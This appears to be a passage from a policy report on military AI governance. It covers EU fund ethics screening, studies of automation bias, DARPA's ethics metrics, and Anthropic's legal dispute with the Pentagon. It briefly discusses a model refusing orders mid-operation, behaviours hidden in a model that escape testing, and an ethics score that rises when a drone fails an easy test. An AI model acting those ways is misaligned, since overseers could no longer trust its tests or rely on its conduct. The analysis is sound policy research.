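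ENAAT appealed, arguing that the public had an overriding interest in knowing that the EU develops weapons within the law. On 1 August 2024 the Commission's central secretariat decided largely in ENAAT's favour, and the defence department had to release two guidance notes on the law of war and a description of its method. The documents included no review of an individual project, and Brunet found little in them beyond lists of treaties and references.

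Some of this secrecy may be justified, since an ethics review may describe a weapon's weaknesses. In *How the European Commission dealt with a request for public access*, an earlier case about one of the fund's predecessors, the European Ombudsman found the refusal to release such documents reasonable. She had inspected a sample of them, which ENAAT could not do. She also encouraged the Commission to make the new fund's ethics assessments as transparent as possible.

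Ethics reviews can be released in part. The European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 1529/2019/MIG on the European Defence Agency's refusal* concerns reviews from another predecessor programme. The agency gave the requester partial access to most of the documents after removing personal data and commercial information.

The Commission's conditions are secret, so it can't prove that they have made any weapon safer, and the weapon designs are secret too, so ENAAT can't prove that the fund has paid for a weapon that Article 10(6) excludes. The Commission could settle part of the dispute without revealing a design by publishing how many projects received conditions and of what kind. A line such as "three projects had to require an operator's approval before an attack" would be better evidence than anything either side has published.

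### A drone with a stop button

An invented case shows why the word "possibility" matters. Companies from three countries ask the fund for €20 million to develop an armed drone that recognises enemy fighters. When its software finds one, the drone alerts an operator and attacks after 30 seconds unless she presses a stop button.

The operator supervises 12 drones. On a busy day each drone finds a target every two minutes, so she receives six alerts a minute. It takes her 20 seconds to check one properly, so she can check three of the six. The other three attacks go ahead without anyone looking at the target. Even the alerts she checks may get little scrutiny because of automation bias, which Brunet describes as people's tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without looking for evidence against it.

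The exclusion is relevant because the drone itself selects the people it attacks. The applicants would argue that the project passes because the operator can stop any single attack, and an army that wanted more control could give her one drone instead of 12. She would then receive one alert every two minutes and have time to check it.

An official who wanted to refuse the money would argue that control isn't "meaningful" if the operator has no time to press the button. The regulation requires the possibility of control over selecting targets as well as attacking them. This argument is stronger than the case for approval if the application presents 12 drones per operator as the intended use. If the application leaves that number to the customer, the project would probably pass. Parliament's original wording would have made approval harder, because applicants would have had to show that someone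 actually controlled the choice of targets.

In this case, the screening could achieve more than the exclusion. The applicants would have to disclose in their self-assessment that software selects the targets. The experts could then recommend that the operator approve each target before the drone attacks, or that the consortium test how many drones one person can supervise. An approval rule would prevent the three unchecked attacks a minute, unless the operator began approving targets without looking at them.

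Such conditions apply to the funded project, and the regulation does not govern the production or use of weapons. An army that bought the finished drone could ask the manufacturer to restore the automatic countdown. The law of war would still apply, but the fund's ethics experts would have no authority over the change.

### Changes to the law

The Commission wants to simplify the fund, and its June 2025 report names the Defence Omnibus, a package of proposals to simplify EU defence rules, as one way to do this. An amendment could leave Article 10(6) unchanged and still weaken the screening, for instance by giving the experts less time.

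The Commission's own evaluation gives little reason to cut the ethics checks. It does not list ethics screening among the bottlenecks in project selection. The time between telling applicants their results and signing the grants rose from 147 days for the 2021 calls to 213 days for the 2023 calls, but the evaluation attributes the delay to security arrangements and the search for national co-financing. Companies and governments also complained about ownership documents and complicated award criteria.

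The regulation covers only 2021 to 2027, so the exclusion and the screening will apply to later EU defence grants only if a new law includes them. In July 2025 the Commission proposed to bring defence research funding into a larger European Competitiveness Fund from 2028. Parliament and the member governments must agree on that fund's rules, and they could reopen the argument over whether a weapon needs actual human control or only the possibility of it.

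## Studies of researchers, engineers and human supervisors

The conditions in a directive or a grant agreement affect military AI only if they change which topics professors choose, whether companies sell, how engineers write code or what operators do at their screens. Researchers have studied all four groups, but few of the studies took place inside a weapons programme, and few tested the official policies directly.

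### What grant calls ask of researchers

Academics often first encounter military funders through calls for proposals. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) started with 46,175 calls issued between 2007 and 2023 from the US government's grants database, and kept 7,187 documents from the Department of Defense. The researchers chose which documents to read closely using a search engine, a program that grouped yearly reissues of the same call, and a model that sorted passages by topic.

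Some critics argue that the label "basic research" lets AI researchers avoid the moral questions raised by military uses of their work. The US Department of Defense defines basic research as study without specific applications in mind, yet officials often name applications in funding calls for basic research. A 2024 fellowship call invites "blue sky" ideas but requires proposals to show a link to long-term national security needs. An Army call addressed to historically Black colleges and universities seeks work on laser sensing that could help direct artillery fire.

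Widder and colleagues also describe a recurring pattern they call "one small problem". Officials praise a method, concede that it fails in realistic conditions, and offer money to fix it. In 2017 and 2018, some funding calls described the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, and several ruled it out. A few years later, officials treated military AI as inevitable while still listing many of the same faults, which they took as reasons to fund more research rather than to wait.

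Widder and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits of their evidence. They call their reading indicative, and they studied calls for proposals rather than the contracts that followed. They did not interview the researchers who applied, so the claim about moral shelter rests on inferring what people think from documents. They also do not report how many calls mention the AI Ethical Principles, a count that would show more directly whether the policy reaches applicants.

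The best reply is that basic research has many uses and its funder does not determine them. Laser sensing can direct artillery, but it can also map a flood plain or help a car avoid a cyclist. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for the network that became the internet. Published results are open to everyone, so a laboratory that turns down military money does not keep its methods out of weapons.

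This argument is convincing for a theorem about how neural networks learn, because nobody can predict its uses, but less so for the laser-sensing call, where an applicant who has read the word "targeting" can foresee at least one use. A funder that favours military relevance also influences which questions researchers ask. A call's specificity therefore seems a better guide to a researcher's responsibility than whether the money comes from a basic or applied research budget.

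Universities classify military research in odd ways. Carnegie Mellon, which gets 42% of its research funding from the Department of Defense, separates weapons research from other military research. It classified Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, as non-weapons research because the university had not mounted any weapons on it.

Even a strict rule for universities would not cover most of the department's research and development. According to the 2022 figures that Widder and colleagues cite, basic and applied research together received less than 10% of the money, and most of the rest paid for prototypes and operational systems.

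### What companies object to

For his doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed decision-makers at AI firms about selling to the Pentagon. The firms varied in size and in experience with defence. He then interviewed some of the decision-makers to find out why they had answered as they did.

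The firms saw the department as an attractive customer despite its buying process. Bowne concludes that contract law and procurement practice are among the biggest obstacles, because AI companies want quick awards, negotiable terms and room to change a product as they build it. In his survey, he also asked firms whether they trusted the department to use AI ethically and whether they were comfortable with lethal uses of their own technology. But he does not stress moral objections as an obstacle in his conclusions, and only one of his six recommendations concerns an ethical framework.

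People who refuse to work with the military may be less likely to answer a survey about military contracts. Bowne was serving in the armed forces, so executives who hoped for defence work had some reason to be polite to him. He finished the thesis almost three years before the Pentagon ordered that its contracts include "any lawful use" clauses.

Bowne's findings are compatible with the company disputes of 2026. Anthropic was willing to supply the Pentagon but objected to two particular uses. His evidence gives little reason to expect a general boycott of defence work, though it can't show how many firms would accept every lawful use of their products.

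### Whether a code changes an engineer's choice

After a company takes the contract, its engineers make many small decisions that no official sees. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether a written code influences such decisions. The code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, covers matters such as privacy and honesty.

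The experiment involved 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Some saw the code of ethics and were told to consider it, and the others did not see it. All then read 11 short scenarios and said what they would do. The scenarios covered subjects such as collecting users' data, code quality, honesty towards customers and the duty to report a problem.

The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any scenario. Murphy-Hill told his university's news service that keeping the code up to date was admirable, but that the team had been "unable to find any effect" on decisions (NC State, 2018).

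An experiment of this size could have missed a modest effect. If the professionals were split evenly, each group had about 52 people. If half of them would have acted properly in some scenario without seeing the code, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 75%, but it could easily have missed a rise to 60%.

The participants were also answering questions about hypothetical cases, with no manager, deadline or penalty. The result therefore suggests that a training slide listing the five AI Ethical Principles may have little effect, because an engineer would encounter it in much the same way. It provides little evidence about the effect of a contract requirement that testers check before the company is paid.

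No public study appears to have directly repeated the experiment with military developers. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several other studies to support the view that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a study of software practitioners, cites earlier findings that ethics codes often lack "actionable guidance".

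One result in the 2018 data is more hopeful. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website that summarises software research, reports that participants who knew a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it. The sample was very small, and people who follow such stories may already have cared more about ethics. If the effect is real, engineers might learn more from an account of how a recognition program mistook an ambulance for a lorry than from the word "reliable". The repository of failures and near misses proposed in the Senate's draft defence bill could supply such accounts.

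### Athena AI and the Australian method

The clearest published example of ethics work inside a military AI project is Athena AI, Australian software that warns an operator when a person or object on the battlefield must not be attacked. It looks for people who are surrendering or injured, non-combatants, and protected symbols such as those on hospitals. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company of the same name developed the software with a government-funded research centre.

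A former military legal officer wrote scenarios in which someone had to make a difficult decision based on limited intelligence. Philosophers, lawyers and human-factors specialists then worked with the engineers to decide how software could help people follow the law of war in such cases. They produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. The team also kept a table that listed each ethical risk, what to do about it, who was responsible and the deadline.

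Roberson and colleagues report several effects on the product. The team added to the AI's training to reduce ethical risks, and balanced the data used for training, checking and final validation. Engineers can trace each neural network back to its training data, settings and test results. An operator can see how confident the software is in a label and how likely a blast is to cause damage. Neither GAO's survey nor the British officers' report could demonstrate such changes to a product and its development.

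However, the authors had a stake in the result. Bornstein worked for Athena AI, and most of the others worked for the research centre that helped to design the system. They write that the project "successfully generated a genuine ethics-focused culture" and that its reputation led to business growth. They give no error rates from before and after the changes, and much of the independent testing had not yet been done. The study also had no comparison project, so the engineers might have kept good records of their data anyway.

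The project began in 2018, before Australia's defence science agency published its Method for Ethical AI in Defence in 2021, and the Method used some tools that had come out of the project. Athena AI is therefore better evidence that engineers can do this kind of work than that the Method made them do it.

The Method has three tools: a checklist for developers, a risk table like Athena's, and a formal legal and ethical plan that contractors would write for larger, riskier programmes. Devitt and Copeland (2021) report in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* that the Method drew on a workshop with 104 people from 45 organisations but did not represent the government's views, and that Australia had not adopted an ethics framework for military AI. Devitt also helped write the Method and the Athena study, so much of the published case for the Method comes from the people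 who developed it.

Athena AI also had an unusual commercial reason to take ethics seriously, because it was selling compliance with the law of war. For a company that sells a faster missile, the same workshops would be mainly a cost. Roberson and colleagues conclude that wider use will require mandates for ethical design, for instance in purchasing and testing.

### DARPA's attempt to measure ethics

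Such a mandate would need a test that a weapon can fail. DARPA's ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) is an attempt to create one. It aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to operate in it. DARPA (2024) announced seven contractors, including the arms makers Lockheed Martin and RTX. T. J. Klausutis, the programme's manager, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

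According to The New Republic, DARPA requested $5 million for the programme in 2024 and $22 million in 2025. The $27 million total is 0.05% of the $54 billion that the Pentagon later requested for its autonomous warfare group. A philosopher whose team had applied unsuccessfully complained to the magazine that Raytheon, now RTX, would be working out the ethics of weapons it would make itself. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for robot arms control, was less surprised, saying that contractors already set the terms for their own weapons.

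The programme was due to last 24 months and has probably produced at least one detailed result, reported in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026). The paper credits DARPA for funding without naming ASIMOV. But several of the researchers work for Kitware, an ASIMOV contractor, and they used a simulator from Duality AI, which had announced that it was joining Kitware's team (Duality AI, 2025).

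Diller and colleagues broke the five AI Ethical Principles down into 135 things that a computer can measure in a simulation, such as whether a drone detects a vehicle in at least half of the video frames that contain it. Each test has a difficulty from 0 to 100, based on conditions such as rain, fog and altitude. The easiest condition sets the difficulty, so a test in thick fog still has a low difficulty if there was almost no rain. The score for a group of tests is the lowest difficulty among those the drone passed, and "confidence" is the share it passed.

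Their own worked example, slightly simplified, shows a weakness in this method.

| | Test A (difficulty 30) | Test B (difficulty 80) | Test C (difficulty 50) | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 30 | 100% |
| Run 2 | Fail | Pass | Pass | 50 | 67% |
| Average | | | | 40 | 83% |

When the drone failed the easiest test, its score rose from 30 to 50. Diller and colleagues designed the system so that failures would lower the confidence figure rather than the score. If an official required a minimum score but forgot to require a minimum confidence, failing this test would help the drone meet the requirement.

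Diller and colleagues tried the method on their own simulated drone, which searched for targets such as mobile radars. In 215 versions of the mission, the drone was good at recognising military targets and civilians, and it usually completed its task. But it often marked targets with bystanders close by, even in the easy versions. They conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

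The finding is useful because a test of recognition alone would have made the drone look safe. But it comes from one simple program in a simulation, and a weapon maker would have good reason to build a drone that did better on the same test. The method also can't measure the reliability of a physical kill switch, which is part of what the "governable" principle calls for. The Pentagon does not appear to require any developer to use the method.

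The University of New South Wales is another ASIMOV contractor. Akay, Tolley and Abbass, who work there and had Pentagon funding, studied how to combine several ethical measurements into one score (*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, 2025). They assume that someone has already worked out how to make those measurements, which is a large part of what ASIMOV set out to do.

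Their invented example ranks two scenarios by how suitable they are for an autonomous weapon. The scores depend on the value of protecting friendly forces and on proportionality, which concerns whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The ranking changes with the weights given to these two factors, even though the weapon and the data stay the same. When the weights are based only on simulated data, proportionality gets 46% of the weight and the first scenario scores higher, by 9.94 to 8.92. When they also take account of an expert's prior opinion, proportionality gets 93% and the second scenario scores higher, by 9.86 to 4.77.

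The data-driven weights can also produce strange results because they depend on how much a measurement varies. Akay and colleagues accept that if casualties were high in every scenario, casualties should therefore count for less. That makes some sense for choosing between equally deadly options, but it would be a terrible way to decide whether to use the weapon at all.

### When the human supervisor defers

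When software can't settle an ethical question, the usual answer is to have a person decide. Engineers at the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB insist in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) that a human should be the "final and sole decision-maker". In one of their scenarios, software monitoring the sea through a submarine's periscope can't classify a fishing boat as military or civilian, so it prompts the operator for help and highlights the part of the image that caused the uncertainty, a harpoon.

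Human supervision depends on operators thinking for themselves, and experiments suggest that people often don't. In 2024, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, and Lauren Kahn published the largest study of this question in a military setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then let them change their answers after seeing advice from a human or an AI system.

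People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, a tendency that levelled off among people who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in themselves also affected whether they switched their answers.

This finding could be a problem for policies that rely on basic AI training, because a short course might lead a wary officer to trust the AI. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in their knowledge, and did not test the effect of training. Their participants were also members of the public, who faced no consequences for misidentifying an aircraft.

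In another experiment from 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked people to tell enemies from civilians in briefly shown images and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, most people reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell substantially. They had decided before the robot responded, so asking operators to decide first may not protect them from bad advice. These participants were not trained drone operators either, and professionals might be harder to sway.

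A small calculation shows why deference matters for a rule that requires a human decision. Suppose that software recommends 100 vehicles for attack and is wrong about 10 of them. The number of mistaken attacks is

10 × (1 − a × d)

where a is the share of recommendations that the operator really examines and d is the share of errors she catches when she does. If she examines all of them and catches 80% of the errors, there are two mistaken attacks. If she examines one in five and approves the rest, there are 8.4 on average, compared with 10 if nobody had been asked. In both cases the records would show that a human approved every attack.

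Even an operator who pays full attention may catch only 30% of the software's errors if all she sees is the same blurred image that caused them. That would leave seven mistaken attacks.

Deferring to the software is sensible when it is more accurate than the operator, because an operator who overrules good advice adds mistakes. But then the protection comes from testing the software, and the human decision adds little. The rule requiring that decision still identifies someone to hold responsible. Devitt and Copeland warn that this person can end up in a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure of the wider system.

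Before it fields a weapon, the Pentagon could have trainers insert known errors into an exercise and count how many the operators catch. The human-judgment rule in Directive 3000.09 sets no minimum share of errors that operators must catch.

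## Disputes between AI companies and military customers

Public disputes have tested the limits that three American companies set on military AI: Google in 2018, Microsoft in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026. Such limits have little effect unless someone at the company can learn of a forbidden use and act on it.

### Google and Project Maven

Google joined Project Maven in 2017 and supplied software that helped analysts find objects in drone video. The company had no published policy on military AI at the time. After journalists revealed the work in March 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter asking Google to leave the project and never to build "warfare technology", and about a dozen resigned. Managers answered that the software was for non-offensive uses. In June they told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended the following year.

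A few days later, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The company said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The employees' protest ended Google's part in Maven. The pledge would arguably have allowed the work to continue, because software that finds a lorry in a video is not built mainly to injure anyone.

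Only Google's managers could enforce the company's AI principles. In October 2018, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles. Google also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so it may have been unable to win anyway. The Pentagon chose Microsoft in 2019, then cancelled the contract in 2021 after a long legal challenge from Amazon.

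Maven continued to grow after Google left. Palantir became its main supplier, with a 2024 contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised that ceiling to about $1.3 billion. There is no public evidence of whether Google's departure delayed the project, or by how much.

Google deleted its list of forbidden applications in February 2025, less than seven years after making the pledge, and nobody outside the company had a say in the decision. To explain the change, two senior executives said that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. In its current principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but does not name any application it will refuse.

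In April 2026, news outlets reported that Google had signed an agreement letting the Pentagon use its AI for classified work. According to those reports, the two sides agreed that the AI was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The agreement also gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, so if Google and the Pentagon disagreed about what counts as appropriate oversight, the Pentagon's view would prevail.

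### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft prohibits customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. The review found evidence for parts of the story, and on 25 September the company cut off the unit's access to some cloud storage and AI services.

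All four elements of enforcement were present in this case, though journalists did the initial checking. An earlier Microsoft review, published in May 2025, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In the later review, Microsoft relied on its own business records, which showed how much storage the military was using and where. It did not read the customer's data in either review.

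Microsoft could act because the recordings were on its computers. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data within days of the August story, and intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The surveillance therefore probably continued, and the main effect of the cut-off was that the unit had to move its data. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, including its cybersecurity work.

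### Anthropic's two limits

The Anthropic dispute is much better documented because the company sued. Most of what follows comes from the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the usage policy for this work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, among other uses that the commercial policy restricted. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

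For a long time the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the limits were in force.

Anthropic had no practical way to check whether the Pentagon followed the company's restrictions on using Claude. It can't see military users' prompts or block forbidden uses. Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. If an official had used Claude to search the records of millions of Americans, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak or from the Pentagon.

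In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but the two limits. From December until early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering.

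Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. The first threat implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to use, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as an essential supplier under the second.

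Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the supply chain label. He also announced that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

### The arguments over the limits

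The Pentagon mainly argues that elected officials, rather than Anthropic's executives, should control the military. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress, which writes the laws that govern them. An army that accepted every supplier's limits might have to fight under a dozen company policies, some written by people who dislike the war. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

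Officials also complained that it was unclear how the limits applied in some cases. A ship's gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles could kill an aircraft's crew by mistake, so it might count as lethal autonomous warfare. An analyst who uses Claude to search a purchased database of phone locations might be conducting mass surveillance or tracking one foreign spy. Commanders would want to know before an operation whether such uses were allowed, and the company's lawyers might disagree with the Pentagon's.

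Asking the supplier to approve each exception to a limit would be unworkable in combat, because a crew with a missile one minute away can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for such an exception. But Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

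Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's conversation with another supplier, in which the executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. The Pentagon could still reasonably ask whether a supplier that questions one operation might obstruct another.

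Anthropic accepted that the military, not a private company, makes military decisions. It objected to the use of Claude in autonomous weapons because its own training and testing suggested that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill. A manufacturer can set safety limits on its product without making policy for the customer. This is a good argument for a temporary limit, but it would weaken as Claude became more reliable.

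The surveillance limit depends less on reliability. Anthropic did argue that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but it also argued that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that existing law was not written to address. The second argument is about what the law should forbid, and the Pentagon had some reason to say that such questions belong to Congress.

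Pentagon officials answered that the two uses that worried Anthropic, autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, were already prohibited, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. They were wrong about autonomous weapons, which Directive 3000.09 allows if senior officials approve them or an exemption applies. They were partly right about surveillance. The law forbids much spying on Americans, but agencies have bought personal data from brokers without a warrant. If both uses had been completely illegal, the Pentagon would not have lost any lawful options by accepting Anthropic's limits.

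The Pentagon's arguments are good reasons to switch to another company, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do, but they are much weaker reasons to punish the company it leaves.

### The removal order

Hegseth's formal letter designating Anthropic a supply chain risk was dated 3 March, and the company received it on 4 March. Some accounts date the designation to 4 March, and CBS News dates it to 5 March. The California ruling dates the Pentagon's removal order to 5 March, while CBS News, which obtained a copy, dates it to 6 March.

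Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave military commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using the products on Pentagon work.

Only Davies could grant exemptions. A military organisation had to show that its work was "mission-critical" and directly supported national security operations, and that no viable alternative existed. It also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. These conditions suggest that the Pentagon expected some units to find Claude hard to replace.

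American forces were using Claude in the war on Iran at the time, CBS News reported, and no other company's models were running on the Pentagon's classified systems. A source told the broadcaster that Claude mainly sifted large numbers of intelligence reports. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said that the military was using AI to help process about 1,000 potential targets a day and was striking most of them, with a human "still in the loop".

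Anthropic's limits did not rule out software that helps an officer choose 1,000 targets. Such software is not a fully autonomous weapon, even if the officer has very little time to check each target. The dispute was therefore about a narrow part of military AI.

It is unclear how far the removal went. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary in Clearinghouse's database of court cases, reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude. But in the California case, government lawyers argued that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts.

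### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, and the company had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of title 10, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the measures | 8 April: court refuses to suspend the designation |
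| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asks for a rehearing on 13 October |

In California, Judge Lin examined the four-page memorandum in which Michael justified the designation. Michael wrote it on 2 March, after Hegseth had announced the designation. In it, he described Anthropic as a "hostile party" that could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation.

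Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it can't interfere with Claude during military operations. A deployed Claude model does not change, and the company can't alter it or shut it down. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before anyone uses it. Government lawyers then dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere during operations and argued that it might secretly tamper with a future version.

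That risk is real in principle, because no test can expose every behaviour hidden in a large model. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other company's "black box" model. It singled out Anthropic because it no longer trusted the company, partly because of Anthropic's statements to the press.

Judge Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech. The two limits had been in place for about two years without anyone at the Pentagon recording a supply chain concern. The punishments came the day after Amodei publicly refused, and Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" when he announced them. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

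The government replied that it would have assessed the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused in private. It also cited its continued negotiations after the public criticism as evidence that it was not retaliating. Judge Lin disagreed, reasoning that officials who really feared sabotage by Anthropic would not have kept negotiating with the company.

Her ruling also covered Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The procurement law lets the defence secretary exclude a company from sensitive Pentagon systems, but it doesn't let him forbid a contractor to use Claude for its own payroll. Judge Lin also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond. She rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

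The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached a different result under the 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had excluded Claude after Anthropic refused to relax its contractual prohibitions. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. It concluded that the designation resulted from the company's refusal of the contract terms, not its speech.

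The majority also worried that a model with too many limits might shut down during an operation. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas called this a "deeply sobering prospect". A model that refuses an order in battle could cost lives, but testing could reveal many such refusals before deployment, and a contract that forbids a use does not make the software stop. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, apparently because she did not think Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

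One of the two laws refers to "an adversary" and the other to "any person", which helps to explain how the courts could disagree. The second term clearly covers an American company that openly refuses a contract term, while the first probably does not. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling and argues that Congress's wording points to different threats.

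Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) notes that the Washington ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. The California ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies, and with contractors on unrelated work, so the company can win that case and still be unable to sell to the Pentagon.

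### The petition for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges, or the full appeals court, to hear the case again. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises four arguments in the petition:

- The majority's reading of the law gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives.
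- Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required, and justified this in one sentence about urgency.
- The Constitution also required notice, and Anthropic received less protection than groups that the government accuses of terrorism.
- The Pentagon's own words show that it was retaliating for speech.

The argument about notice seems particularly strong, because the designation was based on a mistake that Anthropic could have corrected. Anthropic did not see Michael's memorandum until 19 March, more than two weeks after the designation, and the government later dropped the memorandum's main technical claim.

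The court had not decided on the petition by 20 November, according to *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. That prediction rests on only three cases, and even a rehearing might not change the result.

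Even if Anthropic won completely in court, the Pentagon would not have to accept the two limits. Judge Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier, and her order lets it lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer told the judges at the May hearing in Washington that the Pentagon could choose not to buy Claude.

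### The June 2026 memorandum

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum on AI in national security, applies the Pentagon's position in the dispute to future suppliers. The White House issued it on 5 June according to Breaking Defense, and on 6 June according to Klare. The memorandum does not name Anthropic, but Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* quotes Jack Shanahan, who founded Project Maven, as saying there was "absolutely no question whatsoever" that it came from the dispute.

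The memorandum bars suppliers from disabling, degrading or secretly changing military AI. This rules out remote cut-offs like Microsoft's in the Israeli case, and unapproved updates that make a model refuse more requests. A company that relies only on its contract, as Anthropic did, may lose the contract for trying to restrict how the government uses its AI.

Agencies can end contracts "for default or for convenience". In a termination for default, the agency treats the supplier as having broken the contract, and the supplier may have to pay the government's extra costs. When an agency ends a contract for convenience, it alleges no fault and normally pays for the work already done. A company that announced its limits before signing would have a good argument that it had not defaulted.

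Klare reports that the memorandum also bans the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against US citizens. This is less of a concession to Anthropic than it sounds, because the company's complaint was about surveillance that the law already permits.

Breaking Defense reports that the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, uses Anthropic's Mythos model, and that the memorandum allows a waiver for it. The government has thus tried to exclude Anthropic as a danger to military systems while using one of its strongest models for intelligence work.

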